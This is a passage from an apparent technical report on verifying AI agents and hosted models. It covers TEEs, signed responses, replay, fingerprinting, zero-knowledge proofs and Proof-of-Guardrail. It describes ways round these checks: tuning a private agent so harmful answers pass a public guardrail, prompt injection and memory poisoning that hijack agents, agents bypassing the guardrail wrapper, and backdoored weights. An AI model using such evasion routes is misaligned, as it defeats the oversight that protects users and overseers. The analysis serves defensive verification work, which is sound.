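Urgent fixes are the hardest to handle. Suppose the seller discovers on Friday evening that its guardrail ignores attachments. It has a corrected build two hours later, but the reviewer needs until Monday. The buyer can keep using a version with a known leak, accept one that no independent reviewer has read, or stop sending orders for the weekend. It should stop, because confidential target prices are at stake. The buyer and seller can shorten the interruption by agreeing in advance on a reviewer available at weekends and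 a procedure for small fixes, in which the reviewer reads only the changed lines and then rebuilds the whole program.

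## Checking an agent whose model runs on someone else's servers

The seller's agent in the order example uses a closed model through another company's API. The buyer can check the gateway, its policy and the program that sends the requests, but that evidence doesn't cover what the model provider's servers do with them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as switching to a smaller model under load, storing the weights at lower precision, cutting off part of a long prompt or reusing an earlier answer to a similar request. A weaker model might be easier to talk into revealing the buyer's target prices.

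Some endpoints differ from the model they advertise. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights.

The provider may substitute a different model, or the seller may use a cheaper model and tell the buyer that the approved one answered. A check that detects one of these substitutions can miss the other.

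### Confidential inference

In confidential inference, the provider runs the model inside a TEE. The TEE's evidence covers the program, the key the client uses to encrypt its prompt, and a hash of the weights. If the program can load several models, the evidence also has to identify which one produced the answer.

The seller's gateway is the client here, so it should run the check and refuse to send a request if the check fails. The buyer already has a measurement of the gateway's code, so it can rely on the gateway's check without contacting the provider.

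Schnabl and colleagues found that CPU enclaves are too slow for large models, so a practical service needs confidential GPUs. Song objects that this limits the method to particular GPUs and excludes other AI chips, such as TPUs and Trainium. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference that protects customers' prompts and the model's weights. Keeping these secret doesn't show a customer which model is running, so the attestation evidence would also need to include a hash of the weights.

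Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted and Apple's Private Cloud Compute already give clients evidence about the servers that process their requests. But Zhou notes that most hosted models run without the hardware this requires. The usual TEE assumptions also apply, so the evidence is much weaker if the provider has physical control of the machines.

### Signed statements from the provider

A provider can instead sign a statement that a particular response answered a particular request. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a way to add such statements to existing APIs. The client asks for one in its request and can include a nonce. The response then contains a signature over two hashes:

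*r* = Hash(request, nonce) and *o* = Hash(response)

If the answer arrives in pieces, AEX computes a running hash, *hᵢ* = Hash(*hᵢ*₋₁, Hash(*i*, piece *i*)), starting from *r*. Removing or reordering a piece changes the final hash. If an intermediary has a good reason to alter a request, such as adding a safety instruction, it signs a receipt that links the request's old hash to its new one.

Checking a simple response took about half a millisecond in Guan's prototype, which used a simulator in place of a real model. The method works against a seller or reseller that alters an answer or invents one, because neither has the provider's key. It doesn't work against a dishonest provider, which can sign anything. Guan lists five things that AEX does not prove:

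- that the response is true
- that the provider used particular weights
- that the provider added no hidden prompts, retrieved documents or policy text
- that the client can see every intermediate version of a rewritten answer
- that the rewriting was correct or reasonable

The provider's signed response may be enough for a buyer that trusts the provider but not the seller. It is also useful in a later dispute, because the provider cannot deny having sent it.

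### Running the request again

If a model always gave the same answer to the same input, a checker could run a recorded request again and compare the two answers. Zhou describes such a replay check:

1. The sender signs a hash of the input, so the agent under suspicion cannot later invent an input that suits its output.
2. The agent records the model version, the settings and the random seed.
3. The checker runs the declared model on the same input with the same settings.
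4. It compares the outputs. For a model that promises exact repetition they must be identical, and for others their similarity must reach a threshold.

Models often give different answers to the same input even when the settings remove deliberate randomness. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A busy server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two possible next tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

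*MarginGate* (2026) measured how often batch size changes the next token when the text so far is identical. The rate was between 0.32% and 1.27%, depending on the model and task. If the rate were the same at every position, a 200-token answer would repeat exactly about 53% of the time at the lowest rate and 8% at the highest.

Zhou compared answers from nine hosted models, scoring each pair of answers by the share of character positions at which they match. One inserted word can sharply lower the score because it shifts all the text after it.

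| Comparison | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with itself | 0.987 |
| GPT-4.1 with itself | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with itself | 0.528 |
| Kimi K2.5 with itself | 0.169 |
| Two different models | 0.114 |

Replay therefore works well for Haiku and badly for Kimi. At the best single threshold Zhou found, 0.146, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions add up to 43%. For prose, Zhou suggests a threshold of 0.10, which is below the average score for two different models, so a substitute could often pass. Combining four measures of similarity helps. In a separate test, Zhou trained hidden backdoors into three small open models, and replay with ten prompts caught the altered versions about 99% of the time.

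Zhou also calculates how much a series of passed checks can establish. If a substitute would fail on a fraction ε of prompts, it passes *n* independent checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α, the risk of error that the checker accepts, gives

ε = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

With 50 checks and α = 1%, a substitute that passed them all would fail on at most about 9% of prompts. This assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones and that the provider cannot tell the two apart.

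A check costs about as much as the original request, and whoever performs it sees the order data. Only the provider can rerun a closed model, which is a greater problem. A provider that used a substitute the first time can use it again, and the outputs will match. Replaying a closed model can therefore catch a dishonest seller but not a dishonest provider. If one agent in a chain cannot be checked, replaying the others does not verify the whole chain, because later agents may have correctly processed a false message from it.

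Providers can make replay more reliable by fixing the order of addition, but this slows the GPU because it can no longer split the work most efficiently. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating tokens at normal speed, then checking them with a fixed-order calculation and rolling back any that differ. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead tolerates small differences. It measures how far the provider's calculation is from an ideal full-precision one, since a substitute model or heavy compression should produce larger deviations than ordinary rounding.

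### Statistical tests from outside

A client can also test an endpoint without the provider's help by sending many prompts and comparing the distribution of answers with that of the real model. The tool LLMmap distinguishes 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy after eight questions, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026).

Smaller changes are harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a simple text classifier on Llama 3 models with compressed weights, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The classifier scored 1.00 on 4-bit compression and 0.99 on 8-bit for the 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.53 and 0.45, no better than guessing, for the 8-billion-parameter model. According to *Referential Security*, Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that software-only tests are unreliable against subtle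 substitutions.

These tests cost little to run, but they examine the endpoint in general, not the answer that handled the buyer's order. A provider that recognises a test can send it to the real model. The buyer also has to make sure its test prompts take the same route as the seller's requests. The best way is to have the measured gateway send the prompts at random times through the seller's account.

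A failed test does not prove fraud. *Referential Security* points out that a provider's routine changes can also alter an endpoint's behaviour, even though the provider believes it is serving the same model. After a failure, the buyer can withhold the next order and ask for stronger evidence.

### Fingerprints of the model's activations

A checker can learn more from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, than from the text alone. In TOPLOC, the provider records compact, locality-sensitive hashes of the activations. Unlike a SHA-256 hash, these do not change completely when rounding differs slightly. A checker with the model's weights repeats the calculation and compares the results, which can reveal a different model, prompt or numerical precision. SVIP, a related scheme for open models, identifies a model from its hidden representations and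 a secret.

The checker has to run the model, but it can process a finished answer much faster than the provider generated it, because it does not produce the tokens one at a time. The main limitation is access. Song notes that such checks require the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, which the customer of a closed API never has. An independent auditor with access to the weights could do the check for the customer.

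*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) identifies a weakness in SVIP, which lets the provider prepare its evidence after the fact. The paper proposes that the provider commit to the activations at every position before the checker chooses which positions to examine. A provider that used a substitute model must then either commit to the substitute's activations, which the checker can detect, or run the real model as well.

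Running both models removes the profit from cheating, but a seller that wants to steal target prices may be willing to pay for both. It could generate an answer with its own model, then run the approved model over the finished text to get the right activations. The checker therefore also has to confirm that the approved model would plausibly have generated that text.

### Models on a customer's device

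Some agents run a small model on a phone or laptop, where the TEE may have too little memory for the whole model. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model outside the TEE and checks samples of it. The device's maker trains a secret watermark into each layer of the model. During use, a program in the TEE repeatedly picks a few layers at random, feeds them stored inputs and looks for the watermark in their activations. If a watermark is missing, the program stops the model.

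Suppose an attacker has altered *t* of a model's *L* layers and each check examines *k*. The attacker escapes one check if all *k* come from the unaltered layers. Over *r* checks the probability of escape is

*P* = [C(*L* − *t*, *k*) / C(*L*, *k*)]^*r*

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Zhang and colleagues consider a model with 36 layers, of which an attacker has altered four, and checks that examine four layers each. There are 58,905 ways to choose four layers from 36, and 35,960 of them avoid the altered ones. The chance of escaping one check is therefore 0.61. The default is one check per 100 tokens, so a 1,000-token conversation has ten, and the chance of escaping them all is 0.61¹⁰, or about 0.007.

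Attackers are less likely to be caught when the answer is short or the change is small. A 200-token answer has only two checks, and the same attacker escapes both 37% of the time. An attacker who altered only one layer would escape ten checks 31% of the time.

These checks made the model 8% to 9% slower on average, whereas running it entirely inside the TEE made it roughly five to seven times as slow. But Zhang and colleagues designed AttestLLM to protect the device's maker from resellers who install other models, and it relies on a trustworthy operating system. It also acts on the device and sends no evidence to a remote party. If the seller ran its agent on its own laptop, the buyer would need separate evidence that the laptop was running AttestLLM on an unmodified operating system.

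### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A provider can also prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer. It publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that it cannot later match to different weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that running the committed model on the buyer's prompt gives that answer. The buyer can check the proof without the weights or trusted hardware. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it also reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals.

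Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, which can take less computation to check than to perform. To check that *AB* = *C*, a verifier can pick a random vector *v* and compare *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*, which avoids multiplying the two matrices. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime *p* and *C* is wrong, the results agree with probability at most 1/*p*. Practical systems use the more elaborate sumcheck protocol so that the verifier doesn't need the matrices.

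These proofs used to be impractically slow. zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). zkLLM's developers reported 803 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a later run on a different graphics card taking about 25 minutes for 32 layers. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster.

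| Model | System | Time on one GPU | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Sable | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Does not hide the weights |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Sable | 84.7 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Does not hide the weights |
| Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | FlashProve | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, averaged over a batch | Checks one generated token by default |

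Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. The proof for Qwen2.5-32B is 135 megabytes, and one CPU core can check it in 19 seconds. The proof covers the whole answer, including the random choice of tokens. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so the system is suitable only for open-weight models.

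Anthropic released FlashProve, a provable inference prototype, with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU and uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Proving Maverick's inference takes less computation because this mixture-of-experts model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

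Solberg adds that FlashProve reached this speed with batches of 24 requests. At that rate, a full batch takes almost four minutes, so the buyer may wait much longer than the nine-second average. An optional mode checks every token of an answer, but more loosely. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, too few for most agents, whose prompts include instructions, tool descriptions and earlier messages. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic has not announced using FlashProve in any commercial Claude service.

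Both systems prove the computation of an integer-only version of the model, because ordinary rounding makes an exact proof difficult. Sable's version and the original Qwen2.5-32B have the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. None of the 192 ordinary Maverick answers that Anthropic's researchers compared with the integer version's choices matched throughout, according to Ticong. A provider therefore has to serve the integer version, or honest answers will fail the check.

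Song's FlashProve-Next uses ordinary arithmetic and checks a random sample of the calculation, allowing for small rounding errors. By default, it tolerates a provider that skips just under half of the work. If half of the work is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss the errors is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even if a dishonest provider makes 2⁶⁴ attempts to get a favourable sample, its chance of success is at most 2⁻⁴¹. Reducing the tolerance to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. At the default tolerance, a version of the protocol that needs fewer samples took 450 seconds on a GPU to produce a proof for the very small Qwen3-0.6B model.

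### A valid proof about false data

A proof of inference doesn't verify that the information in the prompt is true. If the seller's agent sends the approved model a stock figure of 8,000 units when the warehouse has 300, the model may generate a promise to deliver, and the proof of its answer will still be valid.

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, examines this problem in a simpler kind of proof, which shows that a private number meets a condition. Suppose the buyer wants to know whether the seller has at least 5,000 units, and the seller doesn't want to disclose its exact stock. The seller's agent commits to the stock figure *v* by sending

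*C* = *vG* + *rH*

*G* and *H* are public points on an elliptic curve, and *r* is a random number that hides *v*. The buyer computes *C* − 5,000*G*, a commitment to *v* − 5,000. The seller then proves that this hidden number is between 0 and 2³² − 1, so *v* must be at least 5,000. In Gopalakrishna's tests, a 32-bit proof of this type took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1 millisecond to check.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies only to the number in the commitment. A seller with 300 units can enter 8,000 there, and the proof will still pass.

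Gopalakrishna addresses this by having a measured program in a TEE read the number from the seller's records. The TEE's evidence includes a hash of the commitment, the condition, the buyer's nonce and the action under discussion. The proof depends on a hash of that evidence, so the seller cannot combine a genuine proof with evidence about a different number. The program also needs its own encrypted connection to the database, because the host could otherwise change the number in transit. Gopalakrishna tested the design with simulated evidence, so its performance on real hardware is unknown.

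Even then, somebody at the seller could have typed 8,000 into the database. If the stock figure matters, the buyer needs a source outside the seller's control, such as a signed count from an independent warehouse.

### Matching the method to the situation

| Situation | Method | What the buyer still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The provider offers inference in a TEE | Confidential inference, checked by the measured gateway | The TEE and whoever controls the hardware |
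| The buyer trusts the provider but not the seller | Signed responses, such as AEX | The provider's honesty about its model |
| The model is open-weight and a checker can run it | Activation fingerprints, or replay if the model repeats itself reliably | The checker, which sees the order data |
| The model is closed and the provider offers no evidence | Random statistical tests through the seller's account | The provider not recognising the tests, and no subtle substitution |
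| The model is open-weight and the order can wait a few minutes | A proof such as Sable's | The provider serving the integer version |
| The model is closed and the provider is willing to prove short answers | A zero-knowledge proof such as FlashProve's | The same, and an audit of the committed weights |
| The model runs on a device from a trusted maker | Layer checks such as AttestLLM's | The maker, the operating system and enough checks per answer |
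| The buyer needs one fact about private data | A predicate proof tied to TEE evidence | The accuracy of the original records |

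## What a matching measurement leaves unproved

Suppose the seller's agent has passed every check so far. The chip is genuine, an independent company has custody of the server, the measurement matches code that a reviewer has read, and the approved model produced the answer. The agent may still send the buyer's target prices to a competitor. The guardrail should prevent that, but guardrails make mistakes. Jin and colleagues measured how often their guardrails made mistakes in the same experiment that proved the guardrails were running.

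### The Proof-of-Guardrail experiment

The experiment used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs tools and answers messages for its developer, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its language model. AWS's platform measures an enclave image that contains a small Linux system, the public guardrail and a start-up script. The developer loads the private agent after this measurement. The script starts a proxy that the agent must use for every call to its language model, so the guardrail can examine all inputs, tool calls and outputs. The script also starts an attestation server, which takes an answer and obtains signed evidence for it from the platform.

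In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token. The agent advises against it and adds a summary of the evidence, and the user can type a command to get the full signed document. The general design allows the signed hash to cover both the question and the answer, but the demonstration takes a shortcut and leaves out the question. Someone could therefore present a genuine "No" as the answer to a different question, and the evidence would still be valid.

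All 210 of the tampering trials described earlier ended in a failed check, as they should have. The table shows what the protection cost.

| | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check by Llama Guard 3 | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Answer to a chat message | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Fact check by Loki | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Answer to a factual question | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |
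| Server, per hour | $0.0104 | $0.192 | 18.5 times |

Producing the evidence took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. The delays are tolerable in a chat. The hourly figures overstate the added cost because they compare the smallest server that can run OpenClaw with one large enough to keep the guardrail's entire software in memory. Those servers cost about $8 and $140 a month, respectively.

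### How many unsafe answers carry valid evidence

The content guardrail was Llama Guard 3-8B, a model from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe. On the ToxicChat data it flagged 54% of the unsafe items, so 46 out of every 100 would have passed, each with valid evidence that the guardrail had run. It also flagged 11% of the safe items. Together with the guardrail's precision (59% of the items it flagged really were unsafe), these rates imply that about 23% of the test items were unsafe. For 1,000 such items, the results would be:

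| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 227 unsafe items | 123 | 104 |
| 773 safe items | 85 | 688 |

About 13% of the items that passed were unsafe. The fact checker, Loki, caught 81% of the false answers but rejected 39% of the true ones, and 26% of the answers it accepted were false.

ToxicChat tests for toxic content, so its results don't show how well a guardrail would detect leaked order data. But if the same error rates applied to 10,000 of the seller's outgoing messages, 100 of which contained leaks, the guardrail would stop 54 leaks, miss 46 and block 1,089 harmless messages. Blocking about 20 harmless messages for each leak stopped would give the seller a strong commercial reason to choose a more lenient guardrail.

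### Tuning a private agent against a public guardrail

Those rates come from messages that nobody had selected for their ability to get past Llama Guard, but a dishonest developer can select for exactly that. Because the guardrail must be public for users to check its measurement, the developer can run a copy, test versions of its private agent against it, and keep one whose harmful answers pass. Outsiders never see the failed attempts. The measurement stays the same because it doesn't cover the private agent.

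The average failure rate is a poor guide to such a developer's chance of success. If each version had an independent 46% chance of getting a particular harmful answer past the guardrail, the chance that at least one of *n* versions succeeded would be 1 − 0.54ⁿ, or 95% for five versions. Real versions resemble one another, so the attempts aren't independent, but the developer can also learn from each failure.

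On their project page, Jin and colleagues describe a hypothetical financial agent whose advertised fact checker is switched off and whose hidden system prompt tells it to promote its developer's own shares. Requiring evidence would expose the missing fact checker, but not a developer who left it on and adjusted the prompt until the promotion passed the check.

Keeping the guardrail secret would make tuning harder, but then users couldn't rebuild it and would have to rely on an auditor's certificate. A compromise is to publish the guardrail and have an auditor examine the private agent.

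### Six ways for conduct and measurement to diverge

Even a guardrail that made no mistakes would leave other gaps, which are worth separating because they need different kinds of extra evidence.

| Gap | How order data could leak although the hash matches |
|---|---|
| Parts loaded after the measurement | The seller's private prompt tells the agent to mention other customers' prices when negotiating |
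| Flaws in the measured code | A bug lets some emails bypass the guardrail |
| Inputs that redirect the agent | A supplier's brochure contains hidden text that asks for the latest order |
| Memory that changes after the check | The agent stores the order on Monday and uses it as an example in a quotation on Friday |
| A badly written policy | The policy treats delivery companies as part of the sale, and a competitor owns one of them |
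| Dispositions in the model's weights | Somebody trained the model to reveal prices whenever a message contains a certain phrase |

### Parts loaded after the measurement

A security review found this gap in WhatsApp's Private Inference, a system intended for millions of people. The system summarises users' encrypted messages inside TEEs so that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, cannot read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a configuration file that the system loaded after the platform had taken its measurement. A malicious insider could have used one setting in this file to load code that logged every message to another server while the attestation remained valid. The measurement also left out the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system.

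Meta repaired both faults before launch. It left the configuration file outside the measurement but restricted its settings to safe characters and rejected dangerous settings. It also wrote a bootloader that verifies the hardware tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement. For anything else that arrives late, either the measurement has to cover it or the measured code has to treat it as hostile.

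Jin and colleagues recommend the second treatment for the private agent. If the enclave accepts only prompt text, the agent cannot bring in its own code, but the prompt can still contain bad instructions. To narrow this gap, the measured wrapper could hash the prompt as it loads and include the hash in the evidence. An auditor could then read the prompt in confidence and sign the same hash.

The auditor could be a language model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes an attested audit in which a model checks private code for backdoors, unsafe dependencies and known vulnerabilities. But the model can miss problems, and the code's author may try to mislead it.

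The measurement can also leave out the guard model. In the experiment, the enclave called Llama Guard through OpenRouter, an external service, so the evidence doesn't establish which model gave the verdict. The buyer could require a guard model that runs inside the TEE, or ask for the kinds of evidence about hosted models discussed in the previous section.

### Flaws in the measured code

A matching hash shows which program is running, but that program may still have bugs. Trail of Bits reported 28 issues in WhatsApp's system, eight of them high-severity, and some were in the attestation procedure itself. For example, the system accepted the patch level reported by the processor's firmware without checking it against AMD's certificate, so compromised old firmware could have passed as up to date. The evidence also contained no timestamp or random value from the user's phone, so an attacker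 who had broken into one TEE once could have reused its evidence and keys indefinitely on a fake server. Meta fixed 16 issues completely and four partially, and chose not to fix eight minor ones.

A flaw in the Proof-of-Guardrail wrapper could be just as serious. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent that can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave could bypass the guardrail. The agent could presumably also contact the attestation server directly and obtain valid evidence for an answer the guardrail never examined. OpenClaw is useful because it can run tools, so the wrapper has to confine it carefully.

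Tests that send prompts to an agent and observe its replies will miss many of these flaws. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) examined the source code of the software that builds a model's prompts, interprets its output and carries out its tool calls. One flaw it found was in code that copied untrusted headers into logs that a model later read. No test confined to the prompt could have revealed this flaw, because it arises outside the exchange with the model.

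The most useful extra evidence is a source code review signed by someone independent of the seller. The reviewer should also test what happens when components misbehave or receive malicious data, since Trail of Bits believes such tests could have caught many of WhatsApp's problems. A review can't show that no flaws remain, so the buyer also needs to hear about flaws others find later and stop accepting the affected measurements.

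### Inputs that redirect the agent

In ordinary software, the program determines what happens and the data doesn't change the program, but a language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, and all of that text affects what the model does next. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, give this as one of four reasons why securing agents differs from securing other cloud services. They cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

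Attestation doesn't detect a prompt injection that takes over an agent in the middle of a session. In the case Otsuka and colleagues describe, the agent's credentials remain valid, its model's hash still matches, and the TEE continues to run it correctly. The TEE protects the agent from the machine's operator, but the attack comes in through the agent's ordinary inputs. *Attestation is All You Need* calls the result a "hijacked authorized agent" and proposes monitoring the agent's actions as it runs.

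Signing each tool call doesn't help much either. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) sets out a scheme called AttestMCP, in which the agent's software attaches a keyed hash to every call:

σ = HMAC(*K*, session ‖ tool ‖ Hash(arguments))

*K* is a secret key for the session, and ‖ joins the values. The receiving program recomputes σ and rejects the call if the result differs from the σ it received. Otherwise, it looks up the session and tool in a table of permissions. An attacker on the network can't alter a call without invalidating σ. But when an injected instruction causes the model to make a call, the call goes through the agent's legitimate software and gets a valid σ.

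The table of permissions still limits the damage, because an injection can't add an entry to it. The buyer should therefore ask for evidence of the worst a hijacked agent could do. For example, if the measured code lets the seller's agent send email to any address, a hijacked agent can email the order to anyone, whereas code that permits only the buyer's address blocks this. The buyer can also ask for the results of prompt-injection tests on the exact model, prompt and tools in the evidence, though attackers will try things the testers did not.

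In a chain of agents, attestation at each step can show which code every agent was running. Forough and colleagues point out that it can't show that the last agent acted within the original request, because each agent passes the request on in ordinary language and may change it.

### Memory that changes after the check

A prompt injection can outlast the session in which it arrived. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document that an agent retrieves in a routine web search can corrupt its long-term memory and change its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. In MINJA, one of the attacks the survey covers, the attacker sent the agent only ordinary queries and planted a false memory in 98.2% of attempts. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions.

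A forged record in an agent's memory can have a large effect on its actions, even when its model is unchanged. In experiments for *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), researchers added a record supposedly from a higher authority to the memories of agents built on GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents then made destructive tool calls more often. All three models are now well behind the strongest available, and newer ones may resist better.

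The buyer can't check the agent's memory against a hash fixed in advance, because memory changes in normal use. The buyer can instead check the software that controls what enters the memory and how the agent uses it. Two designs from 2026 do this in different ways.

*PerMIT* (2026) labels each stored item by its source. Everything from a tool counts as untrusted, even an error message, and so does anything the user pastes in. The agent can refer to an untrusted item but needs approval before using it in a sensitive tool call. Computer-checked proofs show that the memory software follows these rules. They don't cover the model's reasoning or, if another language model gives the approvals, whether it approves the right things.

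*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) addresses forged memories of safety steps, such as a note that the buyer has already consented to a disclosure. It assumes an attacker can write anything into the agent's memory, so a separate log records the safety-critical actions that actually happened. Each log entry includes a keyed hash that depends on the one before it. The agent may skip a safety step only if the log confirms the step has happened. The log works only for steps that somebody thought to include, so it wouldn't stop the agent from remembering and reusing a target price.

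For a single confidential order, a cruder solution may be better. The measured wrapper can start the agent with an empty memory and delete everything when the order is complete. The buyer can confirm this from the wrapper's code. The seller loses the convenience of an agent that remembers its customers.

### A policy that permits the wrong thing

A gateway can fully enforce a policy and still leak order data. For instance, the seller's policy might forbid sharing the "target price" field, but the agent could still write to a competitor that the buyer "won't go above 12 euros". The policy hash would match, the gateway would be in enforcing mode, and the message would break no rule.

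The wording of a system prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In the experiments with forged memories, the failures appeared when the system prompt was permissive and largely disappeared when it was restrictive. A reviewer who sees only the prompt's hash cannot tell whether the prompt is permissive or restrictive.

*KNOX* (2026), a design for running generative models under regulatory rules inside a TEE, provides some evidence about where a policy came from. It derives the policy from the user's request, a list of permitted system calls and the applicable regulations, then signs the hashes of all of these together with the policy. The signature prevents anyone from later substituting a more permissive policy, and if the policy turns out to be wrong, an investigator can see what it was derived from. But the signature doesn't prove that the policy captures what the user meant.

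Deciding whether the policy blocks the right messages takes human judgement, which the buyer can support with examples. The buyer could write one set of messages the policy must block and another it must allow, and ask for both to be sent through the gateway in an attested audit. The certificate would tie the results to the exact policy hash. The examples should include paraphrases and partial disclosures, because a rule about named fields is most likely to miss those.

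### Weights that nobody can read

The hash of a model's weights identifies the model but doesn't show how it behaves. Forough and colleagues note that a model poisoned during training will "attest correctly" and then produce manipulated outputs inside a sound TEE. Having the weights helps less than having a program's source code, because nobody can yet tell from billions of numbers how a model will act in every situation.

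Attested tests like those described earlier give some evidence about behaviour, but they can easily miss a hidden trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves on only one prompt in a million. A test with 1,500 random prompts has about a 0.15% chance of including such a prompt, so the model will almost certainly pass. Testers can do better by searching for known kinds of backdoor. Chu's survey includes a benchmark, BackdoorLLM, that covers eight of them.

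Records of how the developer trained the model can help too. Forough and colleagues recommend provenance records for fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to a task, because someone could easily use a late, undocumented round of training to add a backdoor. Such records are only as reliable as whoever keeps them. If the buyer can't get good evidence about a model, it should rely on measured code that limits what the model can do with the order, however the model is disposed to act.

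### What the proof still achieves

Proof of guardrail is still better than a developer's promise. In *ClawGuard*, Sahara AI's announcement of the software, Jin concedes that the proof doesn't guarantee perfect safety but says it does guarantee honesty about what is running. If customers demand evidence, a developer that advertises a guardrail has to run it. If the developer later removes the guardrail to save money, it can no longer produce valid evidence for the agent's answers.

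Only someone who checks the evidence will notice an unguarded agent. In the Telegram demonstration, users get the full evidence when they ask for it, so a developer could send users who never ask to an unguarded copy of the agent. People are unlikely to check every message, but a buyer's agent easily can, since each check takes about 5 milliseconds.

The evidence also helps establish what is at fault when a harmful answer gets through. An investigator can run the public guardrail again on the same question and answer. If the guardrail passes the answer again, the guardrail is at fault, and correcting it will help everyone who uses it. If it blocks the answer, the cause must be something else, such as a flaw in the wrapper, a compromised TEE or a different guard model behind the API. This test works only if the guardrail gives the same result each time and the evidence covers both the question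 and the answer.

Some guard models can also explain their verdicts, but an explanation is poor evidence of what caused the verdict. *RealGuard* (2026) adds an explanation component to a guardrail, and its published examples include a fluent justification of a wrong decision.

Jin and colleagues expect honest developers to benefit most, because they can prove a claim that dishonest competitors can make but not prove. But customers may overestimate what the proof shows and send data they would otherwise have withheld. Jin and colleagues therefore say that nobody should advertise proof of guardrail as proof of safety.

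### Requiring community-approved guardrails

A developer could prove that it runs a particular guardrail even if that guardrail blocks nothing. Jin and colleagues therefore propose that verifiers accept only guardrails and wrappers that the community regards as best practice, based on research, shared benchmarks and attempts to break them. Few users can judge a guardrail from its source code, so it makes sense for specialists to evaluate each one once for everyone.

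No guardrail is best at everything. Two recent comparisons included Llama Guard 3-8B. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on a benchmark called TRACE, which is unrelated to the TRACE record. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, tested guardrails on formats that most of them had not been trained on. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, with 100 being perfect.

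| What the guardrail had to judge | Llama Guard 3-8B | Best in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts (Wu and colleagues) | 73 | 91 (PolyGuard-8B) |
| Models' final answers (Wu and colleagues) | 66 | 86 (YuFeng-XGuard-8B) |
| Records of an agent's actions (Pham and colleagues) | 7 | 71 (AgentDoG-4B) |
| Breaches of a policy, PolicyGuardBench (Pham and colleagues) | 60 | 88 (PolicyGuard-4B) |
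| Breaches of a policy, DynaBench (Pham and colleagues) | 13 | 77 (GPT-5.2) |

Newer guardrails are clearly better than the one in the Proof-of-Guardrail experiment, so its 54% is not an upper limit. But a guardrail approved for one purpose can be useless for another. PolicyGuard-4B, which did best on the first policy test, scored only 7 on records of agents' actions, which a guardrail for the seller's agent would have to judge. The problem is partly due to training. Pham and colleagues raised a very small guard model's score on those records from 10 to 66 by training it on 1,000 cases, each rewritten in several formats.

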